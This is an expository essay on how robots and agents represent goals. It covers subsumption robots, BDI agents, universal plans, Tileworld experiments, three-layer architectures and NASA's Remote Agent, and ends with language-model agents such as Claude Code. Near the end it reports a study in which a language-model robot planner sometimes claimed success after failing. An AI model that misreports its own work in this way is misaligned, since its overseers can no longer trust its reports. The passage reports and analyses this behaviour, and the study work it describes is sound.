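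A better objection is that the destination is very limited. Allen cannot combine it with anything else, as in "the far corner, unless people are meeting there", and no layer outside the explore layer can use it for a different purpose. It resembles a Pengi-style representation such as `the-place-I'm-heading-for`. Allen also gives up the destination easily. If faulty sonar readings make the robot choose a point behind a wall, it eventually stops. After a few seconds, another module detects that the robot is idle and starts a new scan, which replaces the old destination.

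Despite these limits, the destination meets all the conditions for an explicit goal. But Allen has no state that represents having explored the laboratory, so its other parts have no such state to read or change. Allen therefore has an explicit goal for each trip and an implicit goal of exploring. Brooks's rejection of explicit goals thus describes Herbert better than it describes Allen's top layer.

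### Five tests

Writers from several traditions have proposed signs for recognising a goal. Checking a machine for five of these signs tells us more about it than asking only whether it has a goal.

The obstacle test is whether the machine persists when something is in its way. It comes from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. Both move straight towards what attracts them. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for ever, but Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet.

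The stopping test, which asks whether the machine stops once it has succeeded, comes from Cohen and Levesque's account of persistent goals.

The devaluation test, which comes from research on animal learning, checks whether the machine changes what it does when the outcome is no longer worth having. In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them averse to the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, it delivered nothing, so they could not learn from pressing it that the pellets were now unpleasant. They still pressed less. To do so, they had to connect the lever with the pellets and the pellets with the sickness.

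The pellets' absence matters because a simpler mechanism can produce similar behavior. In Kirsh's "refrigerator model of desire", a creature opens the fridge and chooses from what is there according to its current hunger and thirst. It would stop taking food once it was full, without representing any outcome. But it chooses only among things in front of it, so the model doesn't account for how Adams and Dickinson's rats adjusted their behavior to pellets that were absent.

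A machine passes the new-means test if it can reach the outcome in a way that nobody prepared for it. Georgeff's traveller has to do this when she misses her train, and Kirsh asks the same of a household robot. He compares the robot to a radio repairman who has run out of standard fixes and has to work out what is causing the fault.

The editing test is whether changing one internal state, and nothing else, makes the machine pursue a correspondingly different outcome. It applies an idea from the philosophy of causation, notably in James Woodward's work, that a cause is something one could alter to alter its effect. The edit has to redirect the machine, not merely disrupt it. Cutting a wire in Herbert would change its behaviour but would not make it collect something else. The edit must also be one that other parts of the machine could make. Otherwise the toy car Tom would pass, because a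 mechanic can retune its front sensor.

The verdicts below are based on the published designs and the can-collecting library given earlier, because nobody has run the tests on these four machines side by side. The thermostat has a clock that lowers its setting at night.

| Test | Thermostat | Herbert | Allen's explore layer | BDI can collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Partly: it heats for longer if a window is open | Yes, but not in pursuit of a particular can | Yes with people, no with a wall | Yes, where a plan such as `retry` covers the failure |
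| Stopping | Yes | For single steps: the arm retracts once the hand holds something | Yes, when its own estimate puts it near the destination | Yes, once it believes that the can is in the bin |
| Devaluation | No: the clock lowers the setting whether or not anyone is at home | No | No | Only with an open-minded commitment strategy |
| New means | No | No, though its behaviours may occur in an unplanned order | No | No, unless it has a planner as well as a library |
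| Editing | Yes: the set temperature | No | Yes: the angle and distance | Yes: which can to fetch |

The thermostat passes the editing test and Herbert fails it, though Herbert is far more capable, so having an explicit goal is not a measure of competence. The other four tests concern behaviour. Someone who shares Dennett's view can use them to decide how rich a description a machine warrants, but they cannot show whether its goal is explicit. A designer could in principle compile a circuit that passes all four in any set of foreseen situations and contains no explicit goal.

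### What the word "goal" in a program proves

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against taking the names in a program at face value. He advised a programmer who had called a routine UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone could still tell that it understood something. His warning applies to BDI programs, whose source code labels their goals with the word "goal" and so seems to make the editing test unnecessary. In Müller's similar rewording of the standard account of a BDI agent, when something we call a "plan" has a property we call "activated", we say that the system has an "intention" to achieve a goal that we associate with the plan.

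The simplest failure is a label with no effect, like the sticker on the thermostat's casing. If a fixed routine controls everything a robot does, someone could change its recorded goal from "cans in bin" to "cans on shelf" and the robot would still put the cans in the bin.

A goal's label can also be wrong even though the goal controls what the robot does. Suppose a programmer replaces the word `binned` with `shelved` throughout the can-collecting library and changes nothing else, so the program runs exactly as before. Given the goal `shelved(can7)`, the robot still drops the can in the bin, then records the belief `shelved(can7)`. Anyone who reads the code or inspects the robot's intentions will think it is putting cans on a shelf. If she changes the goal to `shelved(can8)` and sees the robot drop that can in the bin too, she will find that the state is a real goal and that it stands for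 a can in the bin.

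## Which tasks need an explicit goal

Herbert could collect cans without an explicit goal, so at least one useful task does not need one. Brooks thought that much of human life was similar. He listed, as a key realisation of the 1980s, that people spend most of their day on routine activity in a changing but fairly benign world, and comparatively little on planning or solving problems. Kirsh interpreted this as a claim that 97 per cent of human activity runs without concepts, on control mechanisms that people share even with insects. He thought the true figure depended on how one counts abilities, and he tried to identify the tasks for which such mechanisms are not enough.

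### Targets that are out of sight

An agent can do a lot by responding to what is in front of it. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a tile that fits now will still be right at the end, so the player never has to look ahead. If she can't tell which of five tiles belongs in a gap, she can try one and see whether it fits. Kirsh calls such behaviour situation-determined. It works only if the agent can perceive enough cues from where it is and no move that looks right now causes irreversible damage later.

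Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that do not meet these conditions:

1. Dealing with other agents, which often means predicting what they will do.
2. Responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, for instance by taking precautions against a future danger.
3. Understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as when following a new recipe or taking advice.
4. Solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper a parcel needs or how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot.
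5. Creative activity, including much of the use of language.

Many everyday jobs combine tasks that need an explicit goal with simpler skills. Someone making tea has to match the water, cups and biscuits to the number of guests, and load the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. Kirsh says control systems like those of Brooks's robots can then handle the pouring and stirring.

The list supports the use of internal representations in general, and only part of it concerns goals. To predict that another driver will brake, an agent needs some model of the driver, which is a belief rather than a goal. A robot can also reach some unseen targets without an explicit goal. Herbert brought its cans back to a collection point using a compass and proximity sensors, neither of which can detect a place several rooms away. A designer can build a destination into a robot's reactions as long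 as the destination never changes.

Kirsh's own drive home is a better case. He is often on autopilot, but he has to choose between Torrey Pines Boulevard and the highway, and his decision depends on how he thinks of the future. A driver who took the same route every evening could let the sight of the junction trigger the turn. If she has to buy milk first one evening, the junction looks the same but she has to turn the other way, so something other than the view must determine which way she turns.

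Brooks's robots were never confined to the present moment. Their finite state machines had timers and registers that could hold values, and Toto could store a destination. Kirsh accepts that linked machines of this kind can cope with a future that follows simply from the present. He doubts that they can cope when the future branches and some possible outcomes favour one action while others favour the opposite.

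Registers allow behavior-based robots to do more than react to their current sensor readings, but they don't support Brooks's rejection of explicit goals. If another part of the driver's control system sets the register to "shop" tonight and "home" tomorrow, and the driver's turn depends on it, then the register holds an explicit goal.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without Representing?* (1994), described two kinds of problem as "representation-hungry". In the first, the agent has to take account of things that are absent, do not exist, or would exist only if events had gone differently. In the second, it has to respond in the same way to things with no simple physical feature in common. Collecting everything recyclable would be an example of the second kind, because a can, a newspaper and a milk carton look nothing alike. This kind is mainly a recognition problem,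 so a robot with a good enough classifier could collect recyclables as Herbert collected cans, without an explicit goal.

The first kind includes only goals that an agent has to represent because nothing in its surroundings can guide it to them. Every outcome is absent until an agent achieves it, but Herbert achieved one without representing it, by responding to a series of things that were present, such as the interruption of a beam between its fingers.

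Choosing between possible futures is the clearest example, because at most one of them will come about. Kirsh imagines a choice between an unappetising breakfast now and a voucher for a five-course lunch. A hungry creature that simply obeyed its strongest want would eat the breakfast. To choose the voucher, it would have to consider the taste and comfort of a meal hours away. A designer who foresaw this choice could compile the answer into a circuit, as Gapps does with priorities. Kirsh objects that wants become too numerous and interdependent for any simple ranking, and the agent then has to weigh them for itself.

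### Orders that arrive while the robot is running

Suppose Herbert's owner wants a cup instead of a can. The robot does not have the skill to grasp a cup, and it has no way to receive the order. Kirsh concentrates on the skill. If the hand responds to a streak of red and a shiny circular surface, it is hard to see how the same controller could pick up a coffee cup. According to Kirsh, Brooks and his colleagues would add more control layers and redesign the system once it became too complicated. He does not object to this as engineering, but he points out that it assumes a robot can go on to grasp new objects without extracting any of their more abstract properties.

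With an added layer for cups, Herbert would pick up both cups and cans as it came across them. To follow an order to fetch a cup and leave the cans alone, it would need an explicit goal like Toto's destination, though a single bit would be enough to store it.

A BDI agent can do more with an order than it could if the order were stored as a single bit. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, describe a mobile robot with explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that the robot can manipulate and reason about these attitudes because they are explicit, which results in complex goal-directed behaviour.

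Marcel Schoppers, the third author of that paper, also developed a method that requires no reasoning about goals at run time. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planner should work out in advance what the robot ought to do in every situation. Events then determine which part of this universal plan the robot carries out. The four condition-action rules that Gapps produced for the can collector are a small example of such a plan. In *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) contrasts this approach with committing the robot to one course of future events.

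A universal plan serves one goal, so a robot that takes orders needs a plan for each order it might receive. If the robot distinguishes situations by 20 yes-or-no features, a complete table has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, for each goal. Fifty goals would require more than 52 million entries, and each additional feature would double that number.

### Ginsberg's objection and Chapman's cake

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that this growth makes universal plans impractical. He knew that nobody had to store the table entry by entry, so he asked how large a circuit would have to be to give the same answers. Suppose that the robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors and a possible actions, and that the plan can switch each action on or off in each situation. The number of different universal plans is then

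(2^a)^(2^n)

A circuit contains g gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate, and every gate input and every action can take its signal from any gate or sensor. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

Every plan needs its own circuit, so there must be at least as many possible circuits as possible plans. Ginsberg concluded that the expected number of gates is on the order of 2^n for n sensors. With one action and 20 sensors, the two formulas are equal at about 31,000 gates, which is manageable. With 40 sensors, the figure is about 15 billion.

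One of Ginsberg's examples is the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can start in more than 9!, or 362,880, arrangements. Nilsson had found a universal plan for this task, but he had given the agent special sensors that registered how much of the word was complete and which block to move next. Ginsberg was unimpressed because such sensors supply most of what the plan was supposed to work out.

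Ginsberg also adapted Schoppers's example of a baby who keeps moving the blocks. An agent with a universal plan would put the first block back each time. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is, and he saw no reason to expect a compact circuit to cover them all.

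He objected to having no way to work out a response when something unexpected happens. He had no objection to preparing for likely events, or even fairly unlikely ones, and he accepted that an approximate universal plan could control walking or play a video game.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's calculation applies to arbitrary functions, and that real tasks are not arbitrary. Ginsberg's reasoning would also imply that vision is impossible, because the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Chapman was defending systems like Pengi, and said he did not understand Schoppers's proposal well enough to judge it.

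To support his reply, he wrote a program called Blockhead that copies a stack of lettered blocks. He demonstrated it on a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ possible configurations. The circuit that makes its decisions has only 152 gates. It never receives a description of the whole scene. Instead, a visual system maintains a few markers, which point to places in the image. The circuit can move the markers and find out what is at the places they mark. Blockhead works as follows:

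1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table, and then jumps to the right until there are no more blocks. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the model to copy.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and puts a second marker on it.
3. It moves a third marker up to the top of whatever is piled on that block and puts the top item on the table. It repeats this until the block is clear.
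4. It adds the block to the copy, whose top a further marker keeps track of.
5. It moves the first marker up one block on the model. If the marker is now in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, Blockhead returns to step 2.

Blockhead can be so small because it ignores most of the differences between configurations. When it clears a block, for example, it doesn't matter which other blocks are on top. The positions of the markers also act as a memory, so the program can respond differently to the same scene at different stages of the task. Ginsberg's universal plans have no memory of this kind.

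Blockhead shows that the number of situations alone does not determine how large a controller must be. However, the figure of 152 gates somewhat understates the machinery needed, because it excludes the visual system, which does much of the searching. Chapman also let that system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, so it never had to interpret an image. His markers are still more general than Nilsson's special sensors. He cites evidence that human vision has similar operations, except for the ability to pick out letters, and he notes that colours would work as well as letters.

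Blockhead also accepts new goals while it runs, although it stores no description of the finished stack. Someone can get a different word by rearranging the model, which serves as an explicit goal but is on the table rather than inside the agent. People use the same alternative to storing a goal when they leave a letter by the front door to remind themselves to post it. This works only when something suitable is in view. If someone asks for a word that nobody has spelled out in blocks, the agent has to store the word.

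### How far structure can help

Chapman's reply leaves open how many tasks have the kind of structure that Blockhead exploits. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Backstrom proved that some do not, provided that a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. For those tasks, no universal plan that is both small and fast can always reach the goal when it is reachable. Small and fast mean that the memory and time the plan needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

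The proof turns a logical puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is a set of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and solving it means finding values for the letters that satisfy them all. In the planning version, the agent can set each letter to true or false once, and it can tick off any condition that the values satisfy. Its goal is to have every possible condition ticked, and conditions that are not in the puzzle are ticked at the start. All puzzles with a given number of letters therefore have the same actions and the same goal, and differ only in the starting situation. A small, fast universal plan that always succeeded where success was possible would solve all these puzzles quickly, and most researchers believe no quick method exists.

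The actions in this problem are very simple, since none undoes anything and each has at most two preconditions. Jonsson and Backstrom also describe an earlier result by Selman, who showed that a small universal plan that always takes the fewest steps is equally unlikely to exist, even for stacking blocks. This does not contradict Chapman, because Blockhead does not try to minimise its moves.

These results do not show that an agent with explicit goals would do better on the hard problems. Jonsson and Backstrom point out that a complete universal plan is easy to construct if it may be either very large or very slow. The slow version is a planner that starts afresh at every step and carries out only the first action of its plan. It uses little memory but may take impractically long to respond. The choice is between computing the answers beforehand and computing them when they are needed.

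The opponents were closer on this point than the titles of their articles suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as a way to save time by using more memory. He found both extremes of this tradeoff undesirable and defended only using more memory. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that cover all situations from stored reactions that cover some, and thought the others accepted the distinction. Chapman granted that people need to make and use plans for many tasks. He thought a person following a plan has to work out how it applies to the current situation, so the plan need only cover the points where the right action is unclear.

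A BDI agent's plan library is also a store of prepared responses to some situations, but the agent looks them up by goal as well as by situation, so different goals can share plans. In the can-collecting program, the plan `drive` is used to reach both the can and the bin, and it would work equally well for reaching a cup. If each goal had its own universal plan, every plan would have to include the driving, unless the designer found a way to share that part. An explicit goal therefore makes it less work to prepare a robot for many different orders, even when a designer could list them all in advance.

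### When the world changes during the task

A universal plan suits a changing world because the robot looks up its next action each time. Bratman and his colleagues had argued that an agent should normally keep its current intention because reconsidering takes time. Jonsson and Backstrom give an example that suggests another reason to keep it. They describe a planner whose plans all work but sometimes include an unnecessary step. Suppose it has to switch on a lamp. If the door is open, it plans to close the door and then switch on the lamp. If the door is closed, it plans to open the door and then switch on the lamp. A robot that completes either plan will succeed, but one that makes a new plan after every action will open and close the door forever.

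To measure how much an agent loses by reconsidering, researchers needed a world whose rate of change they could control. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated grid for such experiments. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Obstacles block its way, and holes appear and disappear while it works.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. They measured effectiveness as the points an agent scored divided by the total value of the holes that appeared. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long the agent took to plan. A bold agent completed its current plan before making another, a cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and other agents fell in between.

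A simple calculation, not taken from the experiments, shows what is at stake. Suppose that a hole is ten moves away and that each move takes one unit of time. The agent reaches the hole after the following times:

| Time to make a plan | Plans once | Plans again every four moves | Plans before every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 22 | 50 |

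If planning takes two units of time and the hole disappears after 25, the cautious agent arrives too late, while the bold agent arrives with time to spare. But if the hole disappears when the bold agent has made only three moves, the bold agent wastes its other seven moves, whereas the cautious agent would have changed course at its next opportunity.

Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents were more effective when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner and could take advantage of new holes. Long planning times favoured bold agents.

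These results support Bratman's view that the right level of caution depends on the circumstances. An agent whose commitment strategy includes a quick check that its target still exists should avoid much of the bold agent's wasted effort without planning constantly. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent has such a check.

The experiments do not show that an agent needs an explicit goal in a changing world, because all of the agents had one. Each chose a hole and planned a route to it, and they differed in how long they kept to their choice. The calculation above suggests that a stored intention would bring little benefit if choosing an action took no time, since the agent would lose no time by reconsidering before every move. An agent with a compiled circuit is close to this condition. In the simplified Tileworld, it could head for whichever hole was nearest at each moment without storing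 a target. Kinny and Georgeff did not test such an agent, so whether it would score more than theirs remains an empirical question. Pollack and Ringuette considered it an open question whether designers could compile all of an agent's decisions in advance for complex domains.

In the later paper *A Question of Balance*, Lloyd-Kelly, Gobet and Lane ran three types of agent in a multi-agent Tileworld and varied the balance between a deliberate problem-solving system and a faster pattern-recognition system. All three types had the same hybrid architecture, modelled on human cognition, so the study did not compare a BDI program with a subsumption network.

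None of these experiments directly compared the two designs under controlled conditions. Brooks argued that ideas about intelligence had to be tested on complete agents with real sensors in changing surroundings. By that standard, Tileworld results could not settle the question. Herbert's trips around the office could not settle it either, because its builders gave no success rate. A fair test would run both kinds of controller on the same robot in the same offices and count the cans that reach the bin. It would also have to record how long the designers take to change each controller when someone asks for a cup instead of a can.

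## Robots that combine planning with reactive layers

While the two camps argued, several groups built robots that combined both kinds of control. In *Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture*, Elsaesser and Slack (1994) complained that planning researchers treated motor control as an uninteresting detail, while some roboticists thought planning was unnecessary. They argued that each camp was right about part of the job. A robot about to hit a wall has to react in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to plan. But if a robot is going to repair a broken device, it has to collect the right tools before it leaves, because reacting to what it senses on the way won't replace the ones it forgot.

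On this view, a robot should react directly to events that unfold in milliseconds, as Brooks argued, and plan when the consequences of a decision are minutes or hours away, as Shakey's builders had it do. But the two kinds of control are hard to connect directly, because a planner that takes several seconds is too slow to steer the robot and a reflex cannot work through a list of errands. Most of the new designs therefore put a third layer between the planner and the reflexes.

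### Three layers and what passes between them

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, traces the design to the difficulty of giving earlier robots new tasks. Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Tooth and a later outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing, but changing either robot's task required rewriting its program. Around 1991, three groups responded with similar designs that put a sequencer between a fast controller and a slow planner. Connell, who had programmed Herbert, led one of these efforts.

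Gat distinguishes the layers by what they store. The controller connects sensors to motors and should store almost nothing, and anything it stores should expire after a short, fixed time. Similarly, Brooks reports that the robot Herbert kept no state for longer than three seconds. The sequencer stores information about the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried. The planner also stores predictions. Stored information can go out of date, so Gat wants the controller to depend on it as little as possible.

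The controller can sometimes fail, but it should detect its failures so that another layer can respond. In Gat's robot Alfred, for example, the controller steered left or right around an obstacle on one side. If the obstacle was directly in front, the controller had no basis for choosing a direction and left the choice to the sequencer. Allen could get stuck when an obstacle was directly in front of it.

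Many sequencers use reactive action packages, which Firby (1987) originally proposed as a purely reactive scheme in *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*. Each package pursues a goal in competition with others while the robot runs. It contains a test for success and one or more methods, each with conditions for when it applies. Elsaesser and Slack's package for opening a door succeeds when the door is not closed. If the door is unlocked, the robot grasps the handle, turns the knob and pulls. If it is locked, the robot pounds the door with a sledgehammer until it is no longer closed.

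A library of such packages closely resembles a BDI plan library, and Gat lists PRS among the languages suited to writing a sequencer. The BDI interpreter therefore fits into the middle layer. The main difference from the can-collecting program is that each package includes its own test for success, while in that program the test was in a separate plan, `done`.

Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997), in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, describe a three-layer architecture called 3T. Its controller, a set of modules called skills, runs on a cycle of milliseconds, while the sequencer takes tenths of a second and the planner takes seconds to tens of seconds. The planner passes down one task at a time, and the system selects an action package whose success test matches the task's intended effect. The sequencer then switches on the skills the package needs and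 monitors that watch for particular events. Images and sonar readings stay among the skills, and only brief signals travel back up, such as a report that the robot has arrived.

The explicit goals are in the upper two layers. The planner has the overall goals, and each active package in the sequencer has a test that specifies a state of the world and ends the activity once the robot's memory contains that state. A skill may also receive a small goal, such as a heading from the sequencer, but a skill that only avoids obstacles has none. Because the possible connections between skills are fixed in advance, Bonasso and colleagues advise designers to use the sequencer or the planner for anything a person may want to change during a run.

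### An interrupted delivery

Suppose an office robot with these three layers has to take a parcel to room 12 by three o'clock. The invented run below shows which layer handles each interruption.

| Event | Skills | Sequencer | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | Keep the robot still | Waits for a task | Plans a route along the north corridor |
| The robot sets off | Follow the corridor and avoid obstacles | Runs a package whose success test is being at the far end | Waits for a result |
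| A person steps in front | Slow down and steer round her | Receives no signal | Does nothing |
| Boxes block the corridor | Stop and signal that the way is blocked | Finds no other method and reports this | Plans a route along the south corridor and checks the deadline |
| The door of room 12 is shut | Stop at the door | Switches to a method that knocks and waits | Adjusts the schedule for the delay |
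| Someone takes the parcel | Signal that the gripper is empty | Finds that the success test is true and ends the package | Marks the delivery as complete |

The skills alone can handle the person in the corridor, and the closed door needs only a different method. Only the boxes require a new plan. Bonasso and colleagues describe a robot at the MITRE Corporation that handled blocked corridors in this way. If the detour to the lift was too long for the robot to meet its deadline, it could abandon the goal and return to report failure.

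The planner can also take advantage of a repair that a lower layer makes. In a simulation of a space-station robot, an attachment point failed and the sequencer chose another. In some cases the new point was also convenient for the next job, so the planner dropped the move it had scheduled between the two jobs.

Some of these robots did well without a planner. Chip, at the University of Chicago, used only skills and packages to clear rubbish from the floor. Over many trials it picked up hundreds of pieces and ran for several hours without difficulty. A robot at NASA's Johnson Space Center searched for people by the colour of their shirts, and its sequencer recorded where it had already looked, which Herbert could not do. Memory and tests for success were enough for these tasks, and the robots did not have to work out new sequences of actions.

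Alfred had a very simple planner. In a 1993 contest, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it, without knowing where in the maze it had started. It followed walls and recorded the turns until they matched only one place on its map. The planner did the matching and found routes by trying every possibility, which was practical because the maze was small. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby because it had no sensor to detect one.

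### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft millions of miles from Earth. Engineers usually send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. For this experiment they sent goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine, and Remote Agent worked out the commands.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the program's four parts. A mission manager selected the goals for the next period, and a planner turned them into a schedule. An executive broke the schedule into commands and monitored the results, much as a sequencer does. A diagnosis program used a model of the spacecraft to infer the condition of its components and recommend repairs. Ordinary flight software carried out the commands in real time.

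When something failed, Remote Agent tried the simplest remedy first. According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, if the camera did not respond, the program would turn it off and on again. If that did not help, the executive would request a new plan. If the problem was too serious, the program would wait for help from Earth.

The engineers tested this with four simulated faults, which JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) lists:

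- The camera appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power it was using.
- An electronics unit appeared to fail, and Remote Agent reactivated it.
- A sensor gave a false reading. Remote Agent correctly blamed the sensor and not the device it was measuring.
- A thruster appeared to be stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

The real faults were in the software. On the second morning, Remote Agent failed to command the ion engine to stop. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, so the plan could not continue. The engineers ended the run with about 70 per cent of their objectives met and prepared a six-hour test to cover the rest. They also wrote a fix, but the spacecraft's managers decided not to install it because it had not been tested enough.

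A second problem arose during the six-hour test. Supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues considered the correct response. Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft's state was no longer accurate, but this did no harm, and the program met its remaining objectives.

The fault that stopped Remote Agent's first test in flight had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report that a program for checking possible orderings of events had found five timing errors early in development. The developers acknowledged that ordinary testing would not have found them. The fault in flight had the same form as one of these five errors.

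The experiment showed that a program could pursue goals on a working spacecraft and recover from several kinds of fault. But the two runs lasted only 35 hours in total, the team had set its own objectives, and nobody compared the program's performance with that of human controllers. JPL's account credits Remote Agent with supplying the clues to its own failure, but Nayak and colleagues describe engineers using low-level commands to get the information they needed.

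At the start of the first run, the planner searched for a plan in a different order than it had in ground tests. The engineers later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid goals differed from the one used in those tests. This was an accidental version of the editing test, since a difference in the stored goals had changed what the planner did. The engine failure showed the limits of a stored goal. The plan called for the engine to stop, but it kept running because the executive was stuck.

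### What Brooks thought of hybrids

Some people suspected that Brooks privately agreed that robots needed to combine the two approaches and had exaggerated his position to draw others towards the middle. He denied this in 1991. He thought his approach could "cover the whole story", both for building intelligent systems and for understanding human intelligence, and that whether he was right was an empirical question.

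Brooks also had a reply to the argument about timescales. All of Allen's layers, including the one that chose destinations, were built from the same kind of finite state machine, so a robot can have slower and faster parts without a separate kind of mechanism for each. This is a good reason not to assume that the slow part must be a conventional planner. It is less helpful to his case against explicit goals, because Allen's destination is an explicit goal.

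Gat concluded in 1998 that the three-layer design had become the de facto standard and that subsumption had reached its limit with Herbert. He called Herbert very unreliable and said there was no record of it completing a can retrieval flawlessly. Brooks gives a more favourable account, in which Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times, found them in some tens of trials, navigated for many hours and "in one finale" did the whole job. Brooks blamed its limits on chips that worked loose from their sockets at least every 15 minutes on average. The one complete run he reports is little evidence that Herbert was reliable, but the loose chips were not a fault of the subsumption architecture.

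Gat quotes two other engineers, Hartley and Pipitone, who had trouble with the architecture itself. They found that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a lower layer could require redesigning the whole controller. Having modules communicate through the world, as Herbert's did, rarely helped them, because very similar situations could call for different actions depending on context.

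The spread of hybrids shows that many engineers found them easier to build and change. In one project, two people adapted software packages from a simulation to a pair of real robot arms previously operated by remote control. Within a month the arms were replacing space-station parts on their own. This is evidence about how much effort hybrids take to build, but it does not establish that a robot without a planner or explicit goals could never do the same work. Gat himself says that the design rests on experience, not fundamental theory, and that a sufficiently fast planner could run inside the controller, though nobody had built one for realistic surroundings.

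Three groups reached the same design, but perhaps less independently than it seems, since Bonasso and colleagues say that 3T and Gat's system, ATLANTIS, grew out of the same work. Bonasso's first version used Gapps for its middle layer. Gapps can compile a designer's goals away, so even a hybrid's sequencer need not contain explicit goals. Elsaesser and Slack proposed that their architecture was necessary and sufficient for autonomous robots before they had finished connecting the planner to the sequencer, and they still planned to investigate where reaction alone would be enough.

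The three-layer design arose because Tooth, though reliable, could not be given a different task. That limitation is a better reason to think that some robots need explicit goals.

### Language models as planners for robots

Some recent robots use a language model in place of a conventional planner. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated robot in a household with a kitchen and a living room. The robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, or swap two objects. The model received each task in ordinary language and called tools to look around, move the robot, and grasp or place an object.

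The tools have the same role as skills and simple packages. The movement tool, for example, finds a path to a named location and follows it. Each tool returns a short text that reports success or explains why it failed, for example because the object is out of reach. This is close to Gat's requirement that the controller detect its own failures. The model can use the report to change its plan.

The model completed structured tasks and sometimes adapted its plans, but it also reported success when it had failed and did not carry out some tasks that came in sequence. The design helps explain the false reports. In 3T, a package ends when a monitor has put the fact named in the package's success test into the robot's memory. In Shaji and colleagues' system, the model itself keeps track of the world and decides when to end the task, and there is no separate record that the program updates after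 each action. The researchers checked the simulated rooms separately to find out whether the model was right.

The experiment tests high-level decisions more than control of a body. The simulator supplied the objects' positions directly and attached an object to the arm when the arm came close enough. A real robot would need working vision and a way to grasp things. Shaji and colleagues suggest that learned policies such as Octo, π0 and OpenVLA could eventually handle the seeing and grasping. These policies are neural networks that turn camera images and other input into movements. Shaji and colleagues regard them as reactive and place them at the level of skills.

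A language model could pass a goal to such a policy as text, an image of the desired scene, or a vector (a list of numbers). Any of these could be an explicit goal if it passed the editing test. A person could tell from text or an image what the robot was supposed to do and compare that with what it did. A vector learned by the two networks might work just as well, but an engineer would have to change it and watch the robot to find out which outcome it represented.

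## Where language-model agents keep their goals

A language-model agent could keep a goal in the text of the user's request, in a list of steps it has written for itself, or in a setting in the program around the model. States inside the trained network may also represent outcomes, but nobody can find those by opening a file.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, is a useful example because its parts are easy to tell apart. A programmer starts it in a folder of code and types what she wants. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* distinguishes the model from the layer around it, which supplies tools and manages the text the model receives. Anthropic calls this layer, the agent's scaffold, a harness.

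### The parts of a coding agent

The model is a neural network that continues a text. Its numerical weights are fixed in training and do not change when the agent is used. At each step the network receives the context window, which holds the standing instructions, the conversation, and any file contents and command output the agent has already looked at. The network then produces more text. If that text includes a tool call, such as a request to run a command or edit a file, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the network again. According to Anthropic, the loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

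The user can write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold loads at the start of every session. The scaffold also adds reminders, such as a note that a file has changed since the model read it. The model can save notes for later sessions, and the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first. A new session otherwise starts without the earlier conversation.

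When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests and the most important code, but Anthropic warns that it may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises the programmer to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md.

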